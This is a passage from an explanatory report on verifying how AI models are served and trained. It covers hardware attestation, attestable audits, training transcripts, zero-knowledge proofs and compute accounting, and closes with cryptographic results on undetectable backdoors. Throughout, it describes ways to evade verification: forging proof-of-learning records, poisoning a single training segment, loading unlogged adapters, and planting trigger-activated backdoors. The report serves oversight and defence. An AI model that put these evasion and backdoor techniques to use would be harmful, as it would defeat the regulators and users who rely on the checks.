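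If a government refuses to let a closed model leave the country, the verifier has three options left. It can ask for zero-knowledge proofs of a few answers. It can send inspectors to record sample answers from the committed weights under supervision, then use these for output tests at home. Or, if it trusts whoever made the company's chips, it can accept a signed report from those chips about what they have loaded.

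## Hardware that reports what it is running

Some processors can isolate part of a computer, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), so that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter what runs there. Using TEEs to protect data during processing is called confidential computing. Phones use TEEs to guard fingerprints and encryption keys, and cloud companies rent them to customers who don't want the cloud company to see their data. A verifier mostly cares about another feature, remote attestation, which lets the chip sign a report about the software it has loaded.

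### How remote attestation works

1. In the factory, the chip maker gives each chip a secret signing key, which should never leave the chip. It also issues a certificate that lets anyone recognise the key's signatures as those of a genuine chip.
2. When a program loads into the protected area, the chip hashes it together with the firmware and operating system underneath. The result is called a measurement.
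3. On request, the chip signs a report containing the measurement and a little extra data that the program supplies.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate and looks for the measurement on a published list of approved software.
5. To link the report to one user's connection, the program creates a new pair of encryption keys inside the protected area and puts the public one in the extra data. The user encrypts the request with that key, so only the measured program should be able to read it.

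The fourth step has the same problem as the Huawei inspections. A measurement is only a hash, so the verifier learns little from it unless somebody can compile the inspected source code and get the same hash.

The fifth step also has a weakness. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a user can check a genuine server and still end up connected to a compromised one. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, is now building formal verification (mathematical checking of a protocol's design) into its standards for such connections.

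### Accelerators and the slowdown

Large models run on accelerators, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those too. NVIDIA's H100 and its newer Blackwell chips have a confidential mode that encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPU. The GPU signs its own report, which the verifier has to check along with the main processor's. Blackwell servers also encrypt the links between GPUs. The hospital company needs those encrypted links because its 800-gigabyte model requires at least five B200 chips, each with 183 usable gigabytes.

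Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested the H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a server with eight B200s.

| Study | Task | Output lost in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
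| Chrapek | Answering requests | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Answering requests, model with 7 billion weights | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Answering requests, model with 30 billion weights | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Answering requests, well-configured software | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Answering requests, unmodified or badly suited software | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

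Asad and Grunseid explain much of this variation. In confidential mode, the GPU does arithmetic about as fast as usual, but each command sent to it takes about 12 microseconds longer because the system encrypts the command channel. In one test, the processor sent 181 separate commands for each step of the model's work, and a step took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode. When the software bundled the commands together, confidential mode made a step only 4% longer. Asad and Grunseid work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and they measured only how much the protection slows the work, not whether it is secure.

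The penalty also shrinks when the GPU handles more requests at once or longer inputs, as Chrapek found on the H100 and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports for the newer H200. Users may notice the delay more than the drop in throughput. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the first word of an answer took 22% to 28% longer to appear.

Even with a 17.5% loss in throughput, the hospital company would need only about 21% more GPUs to handle the same traffic. Attestation takes far less computation than zero-knowledge proofs, which take minutes to weeks per answer, so it can cover every request. But the verifier has to trust the hardware.

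### Checking one hospital request

Suppose the regulator has approved a set of weights, a system prompt and a filter that blocks unprompted recommendations of brand-name drugs. The company runs all three in a TEE, under a small control program whose source code is public.

The chip measures only what it loads at the start. The weights and the prompt arrive later, so the control program has to hash them itself. When a doctor asks a question, the hospital's computer sends it with a fresh random number, which stops the company from reusing an old report. The control program runs the model and the filter. Then it computes

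d = Hash(weights hash, prompt hash, filter hash, random number, request, answer)

and the chip signs a report that contains d and the measurement of the control program. The hospital's computer calculates d again from the approved hashes and its own copies of the request and answer. If the company had added one line to the system prompt, the two values would differ. The company can't simply make the control program report the approved hash, because changing the program would change its measurement.

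Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built one part of this scheme, a proof that a named filter ran. They simulated cheating by changing a line of the filter's code (10 trials), a byte of the report (100 trials) or the answer shown to the user (100 trials), and the check caught every attempt. A report took about 100 milliseconds to produce and 5 milliseconds to check, but running in the trusted execution environment (TEE) also slowed the filter and the answers by 25% to 38%.

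For the hospital service, the reports would have to cover:

- the firmware and operating system of the server, the GPU's firmware, and whether the GPU is in confidential mode
- the control program and the inference software
- the weights of every model that can affect the answer, including any that the filter uses
- the system prompt and any other text that the service adds to the request
- the filter's rules and thresholds
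- settings such as the amount of randomness
- the outside services that the program may contact
- the random number, the request and the final answer

A router outside the protected area can still send the hospitals' questions to another server, even though every report the regulator collects from the protected server will be valid. The hospitals therefore have to demand a report with each answer and reject any answer without one. They also need checking software from someone other than the company, because the company's own web page could show a green tick whatever the report contained.

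Tools that run outside the TEE are a harder problem. Suppose a doctor asks about two equally good drugs, and the model looks up studies with a search engine that the company runs outside the TEE. The search engine leaves out three trials that favour a competitor's drug. The approved model summarises the studies it receives, the approved filter blocks nothing because the doctor asked about both drugs, and the hospital gets a biased answer with a valid report.

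Logging the tool calls helps only a little. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a protected test environment for AI agents, designed for the supervised testing that the EU's AI Act provides for. The environment lists the permitted actions for each request, blocks all others, and signs a record that regulators in several countries can check independently. The attestations add less than 1% to the running time. The record would show that the model called the search engine but would not reveal the missing trials. The company could instead load a fixed copy of the medical database into the TEE and include its hash, or the regulator could require a search service that it trusts.

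The prototype by Jin and colleagues has the same gap. It sent all its model calls to outside services, including those to the model that judged whether text was safe. Its reports therefore proved that the program had called these services, but not which weights the services had used. The safety filter also missed 46% of the unsafe examples in their test. Because the filter is public, a dishonest operator can practise getting past it. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their method as proof of safety.

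### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced a large service of this kind in 2024, for iPhone features that need bigger models than a phone can run. As Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains, the user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose measurements match an entry in a public log can read it. Apple can add entries to this log but cannot remove them without detection. The servers have no remote login and no general-purpose logging, and they delete the user's data after answering.

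Apple also publishes the software image behind each entry. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can download these images, run them in a virtual environment on a Mac and read the source code of certain key components. Apple offers $100,000 for a way to run software that the attestation does not cover, and up to $1 million for an attack on users' requests. It also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that prepares the servers for use.

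Apple can publish a version up to 90 days after it enters the log, so devices may trust software that outsiders have not yet been able to inspect. Researchers could later find that a version was malicious, and Apple could not erase the log entry for that version. The risk of exposure should deter a company that depends on its customers' trust, but it would matter much less to a state that wanted one week of access to a minister's medical questions.

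In June 2026 Apple extended the design to Google's data centres, with NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and a Google security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the hardware. Apple requires attestation that relies on at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data if compromised. InfoQ (2026) reports that DigiCert is providing an attestation separate from Google's own checks. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview period.

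Other companies are building similar services. Cohere says that neither it nor its cloud providers can see the data customers send to its service (Kerner, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, 2026). It plans to publish the full serving software so that auditors can check that it does not log or leak data. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announces a memory that persists between sessions. A regulator checking such a service would also need to account for the memory, because stored information can change an answer and is not included in the measurement taken at startup.

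These services are mainly meant to protect privacy. The hospital regulator also wants to know how the model behaves, and a report identifying the weights helps with this only if someone has tested those weights.

### Safety tests inside protected hardware

A company may refuse to give an auditor its weights, and the auditor may refuse to give the company the test questions, since the company could train the model to pass them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose putting both into a TEE:

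1. The TEE starts from a public software image and sends both sides a signed report containing an encryption key.
2. The company uses this key to encrypt its weights, and the auditor uses it to encrypt the tests.
3. The TEE runs the tests and releases a single overall result.
4. The chip signs a statement that links this result to the hashes of the weights, the test program and the test data. The statement goes into a public log.
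5. When the service is in use, another TEE loads the weights only if their hash matches the audited one, and it issues a signed report with each answer.

The design also lets a regulator confirm that a compressed model comes from the original without having either file. A TEE does the rounding itself and signs a statement that links the hashes of the two files.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the scheme on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The hardware they chose could not use GPUs, so the prototype ran at fewer than two tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on a similar unprotected processor and $0.12 on the GPU. The later measurements on NVIDIA chips suggest that a version with protected GPUs would cost far less.

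A regulator might need only a few protected machines for this. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which discusses a proposed type of verification chip, suggests that if such chips are scarce, governments could use them just to test the finished model. The regulator would then need another way to check that the hospitals' servers run the tested weights.

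### If the operator owns the building

Chip makers designed these protections mainly to keep a cloud company's software away from a tenant's data. The hospital company might own the building and could spend months alone with the machines. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken the current protections.

Technical papers differ on whether to trust the hardware against physical attacks. Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption to stop them. Duddu and colleagues, whose system runs on Intel and NVIDIA chips, exclude attacks that need physical access. A verifier facing a hostile owner should assume that physical attacks may succeed.

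Apple, which makes the chips for its original servers, accepts that a sophisticated attacker with physical access might defeat some of the hardware's protections and extract data. It tries to make such attacks expensive and limit the damage. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch. Several teams check the server again when it arrives at the data centre, and an observer from outside Apple monitors the process. Requests carry no personal information that would help route them, and they pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address, so an attacker who had broken into one server could not steer a particular person's questions to it.

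These measures make sense against an intruder who gains access to a few servers. They would be much weaker against the operator, which owns every server and employs the teams that check them. The only remaining obstacles would be the outside observer and the relay company.

The simplest remedy is for the hospital company to rent protected servers from a host that the regulator trusts. The company would control the software but could not touch the hardware, and attestation would show which software it had loaded. Private Cloud Compute now divides control in a similar way, since Apple decides which software may run in Google's data centres. The host could still attack the hardware or help the company do so, so the regulator would need a say in choosing it.

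If the company insists on keeping the servers in its own building, they could go into enclosures that show whether anybody has opened them. Baker and colleagues list designing and manufacturing tamper-proof server enclosures among the problems that still need work, and they expect that hostile states could get around hardware-based verification until there is substantial progress. Both sides would also have to trust the enclosure, since the company might open it and the regulator might have put something inside.

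Inspectors would then have to visit to examine the seals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests they also count the chips, check their identifying numbers and audit the site's security. To look for undeclared chips, they could compare the building's power use with what the declared chips should need. According to the paper, checking for tampering is easy if the chips show it clearly. Confirming that a site is secure enough to protect the weights from theft may be harder.

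Inspectors can discover a broken seal only at their next visit. If they find one in June and last visited in March, the hospitals may have relied on false reports for three months. The hospitals could recheck old answers for bias, but they could not recover stolen patient records.

### Who could still forge a report

Even if the chip is in a trusted building, the verifier has to trust the chip maker. A dishonest maker could keep copies of the signing keys or build a hidden weakness into the chip, and its government could order it to do either. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as one of the severe security challenges for this approach. A verifier could scan a finished chip and compare its physical layout with the published design, but they also list this as an open research problem.

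An American regulator could trust the chips' signatures fairly well if the hospital company used Intel and NVIDIA chips, because a rival state would find it hard to enlist American chip makers in a forgery. The regulator could trust the signatures much less if the company used chips made in its own country. Apple's two-vendor rule guards against one dishonest or compromised supplier, but it would not reassure a Chinese regulator, because Intel, NVIDIA and Google are all subject to the US government.

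The verifier also has to trust the people who reviewed the control program and approved its measurement. Jin and colleagues warn that a flaw in the measured program could let unmeasured parts of the service bypass the filter. Who approves updates also matters. Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved, so the operator controls which versions are approved. A regulator that distrusts a company would want to require its own signature, as well as the company's, before any version can run.

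Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several chip makers' hardware. Rivals who trust different makers could then each rely on the report from the hardware they trust. If an American chip and a Chinese chip produced the same result, both governments might accept it. But the company's weights and the auditor's tests would then be on both chips, and a weakness in either chip could expose them.

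## Checking how a model was trained or fine-tuned

A signed report from a trusted chip can show that the approved weights are being used to answer the hospitals' requests, but those weights may already favour the owner's drug. The regulator therefore also wants to check the company's claim that it produced the weights by running the stated code on the stated data from the stated starting point, with nothing added or left out.

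The last clause is the hardest to verify. Suppose the company trains a model honestly in January and records every step, then fine-tunes a copy on the owner's marketing material in February without recording it. The January record is still accurate, but no amount of checking it will reveal the February run.

The regulator's chances of finding such a run depend on how the company uses the result. If the company serves the February weights, their hash will not match the last one in the January record. If the secret run took place before January, the bias is in the starting weights, so the regulator has to verify those too. The company could also use a hidden model to write some of the January training data, and an accurate list of the texts would not show where they came from. If the company uses the February model only for other customers, examining the hospitals' model will not reveal the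 secret run.

### Recomputing parts of a training run

The regulator could repeat the entire training run. But as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them combined. A cheaper method is to have the company keep a training transcript and recompute parts of it:

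1. Before training, the company fixes its data, code and settings and gives the regulator their hashes.
2. A public formula turns the hashes of the data into a random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data.
3. During training, the company regularly saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights so far) and sends the regulator its hash. The work between two checkpoints is a segment.
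4. After training, the regulator picks some segments at random.
5. For each one, a trusted computer loads the first checkpoint, trains on the declared data and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The two results may differ slightly because of rounding, so the regulator calculates the error by dividing the gap between them by the average distance the weights moved during the segment. Suppose the toy spam filter starts a segment with weights of 0.5 and −2, and the company reports that it ended at 0.6 and −1.7. The regulator trains on the declared emails and gets 0.6 and −1.9. The results are 0.2 apart. The weights moved 0.32 in the company's version and 0.14 in the regulator's, an average of 0.23, so the error is about 87%. If the company had reported 0.601 and −1.9, the error would be under 1%, and rounding could explain it.

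The method grew out of *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which was partly about settling disputes over stolen models. A thief has the final weights but not the intermediate ones, and Jia and colleagues argued that faking those would take at least as much work as training. Other researchers soon found ways to forge such records, in papers including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). For example, a forger could choose "random" starting weights close to the finished model, or invent data that pushed the training towards it.

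The second step above, from Choi and colleagues, is meant to block both tricks. If the forger changes a single bit of the data, the starting weights and the order of the data change completely. This protection matters more to the regulator than to the victim of a theft, because the hospital company did train the model and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than it spent on training.

Choi and colleagues also found a test that takes little enough computation to run on every segment. A language model is briefly better at predicting texts it has just trained on than other texts, so each checkpoint should show this effect for the data declared just before it. Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much computation as the training. The test can reveal that a company skipped data or spliced two runs together, but not that it added data, because the regulator doesn't know which texts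 to test. Recomputing the segment where the data was added does reveal it, but Choi and colleagues concede that their method can miss modest additions in a few segments and can't yet detect backdoors.

### How many segments to recompute

Suppose the transcript has 1,000 equal segments and recomputing one costs as much as the original work. The regulator chooses segments at random, and recomputing an altered segment always exposes it. The chance of finding at least one is:

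| Segments altered | 10 recomputed (1% of training cost) | 50 recomputed (5%) | 200 recomputed (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |

Checking random segments of a training run works well against a company that skips a tenth of the training to save money, but badly against one that slips its marketing material into a single segment. Every later segment would pass a check because it correctly continues from the corrupted checkpoint, so the regulator has to pick the one bad segment. A 99% chance of finding it would take 99% as much compute as the training.

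The company may need to change only one segment of training to achieve its purpose. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a few data points can plant a backdoor. The change might also be small enough to pass as a rounding difference, which is a good reason to demand an exact match.

### Getting two computers to agree exactly

Two honest training runs can end in different weights. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that this happens whenever they start from different random weights, so the transcript has to specify the random seed. Even with the same seed, the final weights can differ because different types of chip round differently, and each rounding error carries into the next training step.

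Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn distinguish between getting the same result twice on one machine, which many programs have a setting for, and getting it on different kinds of machine, which requires much more control. Gensyn's software makes every chip add numbers in one fixed order, round at the same points and treat extremely small numbers as zero. It calculates each random number from the seed and a position in a list, so the result does not depend on how a chip divides up the work.

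Gensyn used this software to train OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights. It published the data, the code, a hash for every training step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary graphics card or an Apple laptop and check that every bit matches. No single volunteer could repeat the whole run, so Gensyn wants many people to check different steps.

Exactness slowed the training, which took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs using software that ran about five times slower than a well-optimised ordinary version. The arrangement also requires publishing everything, which a company with trade secrets or patient records would refuse to do.

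Making training exactly repeatable may slow it much less if the regulator can use the same type of chip as the company. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that exact repeatability slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight identical GPUs. The slowdown depends heavily on the software. According to *DASH* (2026), the repeatable mode of one widely used software component can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%, although better scheduling recovers some of the loss. For small models, the method in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) eliminated the differences in results between three types of NVIDIA GPU.

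Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, recheck the work during training. A program on the company's computers signs a record of every update and repeats a random 1% of them. With a model of 2 billion weights, this made training take at most 1.19 times as long. The program caught nearly all attempts to add, remove or replace enough data to poison the model, but these experiments spread the changes evenly over the run. If a company put them all into one update, a 1% sample should have only about a 1% chance of catching it.

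Liu and Sharma's record also lets a verifier with access to the training data check whether it included a particular text. The regulator could check for the owner's brochures, but not for texts it has never seen. The fast version works only if the company cannot forge or alter the signing program, which Liu and Sharma disguise but do not protect with special hardware. That may be enough for an academic leaderboard, one of the uses they have in mind, but a state-backed operator could assign a team of specialists to try to forge or alter the program.

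### AFTUNE: rechecking small blocks in protected hardware

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights they never see. The customer supplies the data and settings. A trusted execution environment (TEE) at the cloud company rechecks the fine-tuning and outputs only the verdict.

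A TEE on an ordinary processor has too little memory for a large model, so AFTUNE divides the work into small blocks. Each block covers a few neighbouring layers for a few training steps. If each block covers 4 layers and 8 steps, training a 32-layer model for 128 steps takes 8 × 16 = 128 blocks.

During training, the cloud company saves only what crosses the edges of each block:

- the activations that enter and leave its layers
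- the gradients, which tell each layer how to adjust its weights
- the weights and the optimiser's state (running averages that some training methods keep) at the start and end of its steps.

The company stores these numbers and sends their hashes to the customer. A block's edges determine everything inside it, so the TEE can recompute the contents later.

After training, the customer chooses a block. The TEE loads the saved numbers, checks them against the customer's hashes and repeats the computation, allowing for small rounding differences. The company calculated those hashes, but it can't simply invent them, because each block's output is the next block's input. The chain leads back to the customer's own data and to a hash of the original model, which the company has to publish before it agrees to the job.

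Fine-tuning two models on 2,048 examples gave these results:

| Model | Layers × steps per block | Extra training time | Data stored | Time to recheck a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 × 4 | 36% | 201 GB | 21 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 8 | 21% | 146 GB | 48 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 16 | 18% | 131 GB | 76 seconds |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 × 4 | 28% | 304 GB | 30 seconds |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 8 | 17% | 206 GB | 78 seconds |
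| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 16 | 11% | 179 GB | 122 seconds |

The company may need up to 40 seconds to prepare a block. Larger blocks need fewer hashes and less storage, but a dishonest company can then fit its changes into fewer blocks. The storage is large for such a small job, since the weights of Llama-3.1-8B take up only about 16 gigabytes.

A customer who knows what kind of cheating to look for can do better than rechecking blocks at random. If the company replaced 10% of the training examples with poisoned ones, Jin, Zhang and colleagues calculate that rechecking a random 20% of the blocks would catch it 36% of the time. Rechecking only 10% of the blocks, all in the first layers, where the data enters, would catch it 97.8% of the time. Direct tampering with the weights is harder to find. If it affects one block, the chance of catching it equals the share of blocks that the customer rechecks.

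The system's designers acknowledge that a broken TEE defeats the system and that a customer who checks only a sample of the blocks may miss something. For a job this small, however, the customer doesn't need to sample. One TEE could recheck all 128 blocks of the middle Llama configuration in about two hours, including preparation, and several TEEs could share the work.

AFTUNE assumes that the customer wrote the training data, but in the hospital case the company chose it. Every block could pass even if the dataset contained 500 invented case reports praising the owner's drug, so somebody would have to read the data too. The company also made the original model and could have built in the bias before publishing the model's hash.

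### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would let the company prove that it followed the declared procedure without revealing its weights or data, and without a trusted chip. For each training step, the company has to prove that it ran the model correctly on some data, as it would when proving an answer, and also that it calculated the gradients and updated the weights correctly.

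The largest models used in such proofs have 13 billion weights, but the proofs at that size cover only a light form of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), later renamed VeriLoRA, introduced the method for proving this kind of fine-tuning. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At the slowest rate, proving a run of 128 steps would take almost nine hours. A company could manage that for an occasional update, but a million steps would take nearly eight years.

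Proofs of ordinary training, which changes all the weights, are less developed. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an older image model. The paper's own method doesn't use the training history. The company commits to its finished weights, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the company proves how well the model does on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and this time doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. A regulator could use this method to check the model's behaviour on chosen texts without seeing the weights, but would not learn what else the company had trained the model on.

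Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think proofs of full training runs are possible within about three years. In their design, the company records hashes as it trains the model and proves only the steps that an auditor later selects. They estimate this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, but they have not built it and list thirteen open problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or running only part of the network for each word, and many leading models use both.

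The company's own hashes are not enough, because it could invent a consistent record of a training run that its computers never performed. One proposed remedy is a device, ideally owned by the auditor, that monitors the cables between the machines and makes its own hashes of the traffic. The auditor can then check that the recorded run matches what the machines sent each other.

### Looking for runs that nobody recorded

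Even a perfect transcript covers only the training runs that the company declares. To rule out undeclared runs, the verifier has to account for how the company's computers were used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes this as compute accounting. The company shows what each declared job was and that these jobs, together with idle time, add up to the full capacity of its chips.

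Suppose the hospital company has 100 chips, which provide 72,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. Secretly fine-tuning a model on eight chips for ten hours would use 80 chip-hours, or about 0.1% of the total. To detect this, the records would have to be accurate to within 0.1%, but restarts, faults and idle time at night could easily account for more than that. The company could also do the fine-tuning on eight chips rented elsewhere.

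Physical measurements can help check declarations. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that learns how much electric current a GPU draws during declared work and raises an alarm when the pattern does not fit. In the paper's tests, the monitor flagged every type of evasion without being given examples of hidden training, and raised no alarm when the GPU was only generating text. It could not distinguish hidden training from work unrelated to AI, so an alarm shows only that the work was undeclared. The paper warns that a monitor can pass such tests and still miss other hidden work.

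Several other proposals aim to find very large runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing chips into small groups with slow connections between them, so that the groups can't train one big model together. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* similarly relies on the fact that answering requests splits naturally into separate jobs, while training a leading model does not. A small fine-tuning run could fit inside one group of chips, so neither method would probably stop it.

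Another option is to commit to all the data that goes in or out of a data centre, as Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. If the company fine-tuned the model abroad, it would have to bring the new weights in, and the inspectors could ask it to explain the transfer. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, adds memory wiping as a defence, which could remove undeclared copies already inside the data centre.

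### Why fine-tuning is a separate problem

Fine-tuning takes so little computation that it is easy to check when declared and very hard to find when undeclared. In the AFTUNE experiments, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 2,048 examples took 45 seconds. A regulator with the starting weights, the data and the seed could repeat a job of that size in full, so the company could not hide anything in an unchecked segment. But a company that wanted to keep the job secret would have to conceal less than a minute of computing.

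Even so, fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can teach a model to recommend one particular drug, or can undo safety training that took its developer months. The regulator therefore has to look for traces of the change itself, and three kinds of evidence are available.

If a company says it didn't change its model between March and June, a regulator can compare hashes of the weight files from those two dates to see whether they differ. If the company declares an update and shares the training data, the regulator can repeat the update from the March weights and check whether the result matches the June weights. Without the data, the regulator can still subtract one file from the other to see which weights changed and by how much, but this reveals little about what the model learned. Comparing two snapshots also misses temporary changes, such as the company serving altered weights for a week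 in April and then restoring the old file.

LoRA stores its added weights in a separate file called an adapter. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, the adapter might contain two smaller tables, of 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192. Together these hold about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% of the original table's 67 million. If the company merges a declared adapter into the model, the regulator can subtract the old weights from the new ones and check that the difference matches the adapter's changes. This check doesn't reveal whether the company mixed undeclared examples into the adapter's training data, because their effect is contained in the same file.

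Adapters also create a loophole. The serving software can load an adapter alongside the model and apply it only to certain requests. This changes the answers to those requests, but the hash of the main weights file still matches because the file hasn't changed. The regulator therefore has to require hashes of all adapters too, and a signed report from a chip has to cover them.

**Update logs.** A log can record who changed the model, when, why and with what data, none of which is in the weights file. A deceptive company can leave an entry out, so the log is more useful if a separate system records an hourly hash of the weights in use. If the hash changes without a matching log entry, the regulator can ask about that change.

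Reinforcement learning complicates the record because the model writes its own practice answers during training, and a scoring program rewards the good ones. The company can't commit to data that doesn't exist yet, and Choi and colleagues exclude this kind of training from their method. The company can still save each answer and score during training. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab and the slime project have made reinforcement learning fully repeatable, so a verifier could rerun it. The verifier would also have to examine the scoring program, since one that gives slightly higher marks to answers naming the owner's drug would produce the bias without any suspicious training text.

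### What a promise to retrain would need

The new American owners of TikTok have promised to retrain a licensed recommendation algorithm on local data. For an outsider to verify a promise like this, the new operator would have to record at least the following for every model it retrains:

- **The starting point.** If the operator says that it started afresh, anyone with the seed can regenerate the random starting weights and compare hashes. If it started from the licensed weights, the record should say so, because some of their behaviour may survive.
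- **The data and its origin.** Hashes fix which viewing records went into the training, but do not show that they came from local users. The servers that collect the records could sign them on arrival, and the operator would have to list any it removed.
- **The target.** A ranking model learns to predict something, such as how long a user will watch. If the target includes scores from the licensor's old model, the new one can learn the old bias even with fresh weights and genuine local records.
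- **The run itself.** This means the code, settings, data order and checkpoints, with enough detail for an outsider to recompute segments of its own choosing.
- **The result.** The final hash has to match the model that ranks videos for users, including after each later update.

A recommendation model may need new data every day, so a single training transcript will soon be out of date. Choi and colleagues extend their method to data that arrives in large batches. The operator derives a new seed from each batch and continues training from the last checkpoint. This approach would not work for a model that learns continuously from each click.

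Viewing records are private, which limits who can rerun any of the training to check it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that would confirm the operator followed the data-use rules while revealing only hashes of those rules, the dataset, and the starting and final weights. An auditor could confirm that every training example came from the approved dataset without seeing any user's history. Someone would still have to check that the approved dataset was what the operator said it was.

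## Whether a model with known weights can still hide behaviour

Suppose the hospital company passes every check on its weights and training. It uses the approved weights to answer every request, and each training segment that the regulator recomputes matches the record. The regulator then knows exactly which model the hospitals use, but still has to find out how the model behaves. The weights and settings together determine the response to any request, but nobody can list all the responses or work them out by inspecting the weights.

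Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a genuine product that passed its test but behaved differently in use. The company sold about 11 million cars with software that detected laboratory tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

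US regulators had tested the same cars and software that Volkswagen sold, but the software ran the emissions controls fully only when it detected a test. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They published their results in 2014, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. An engineer might have found the condition sooner by reading the source code, but a model's weights may not contain a similar condition in a form that an engineer could read.

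### What cryptographers have proved

A backdoor in a model is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proved that a malicious trainer can plant some backdoors that no practical test will find. The proof concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In the paper's example, a bank uses one to approve or refuse loans. With a secret key, the trainer can reverse the model's decision on any application by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount.

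The guarantee depends on what the tester can see:

| Tester's access | Models covered | What no practical test can do |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | Any classifier | Find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ |
| All the weights and training data | Two simple types that start from random features of the data | Tell the altered model from an honestly trained one |

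One of the two simple types of model passes the data through randomly chosen waves, and the other is a network with a single hidden layer. Both results rely on the assumption, also used in modern encryption, that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. A tester with unlimited computing power could find the backdoors.

In the second case, the trainer uses the agreed data and procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. A regulator who recomputed the whole run from those numbers would find nothing wrong. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply the random numbers, or that several parties could generate them jointly. Choi and colleagues propose deriving the starting weights from a hash of the data, which should also make this trick much harder.

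The first result applies to a model of any size that acts as a classifier, but only when the tester cannot read the weights. Nobody has proved the second result for large language models. Neither result shows that every backdoor is undetectable, and an operator who plants one by ordinary fine-tuning may leave traces.

The theorem also does little to show that an operator could hide a broad bias. Inputs that activate the backdoor have to be extremely rare in ordinary data, or tests on ordinary data would reveal it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a company that favours its own drug in thousands of consultations, though it comes much closer to covering one that can slip a secret phrase into a single patient's file.

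### Removing a backdoor without finding it

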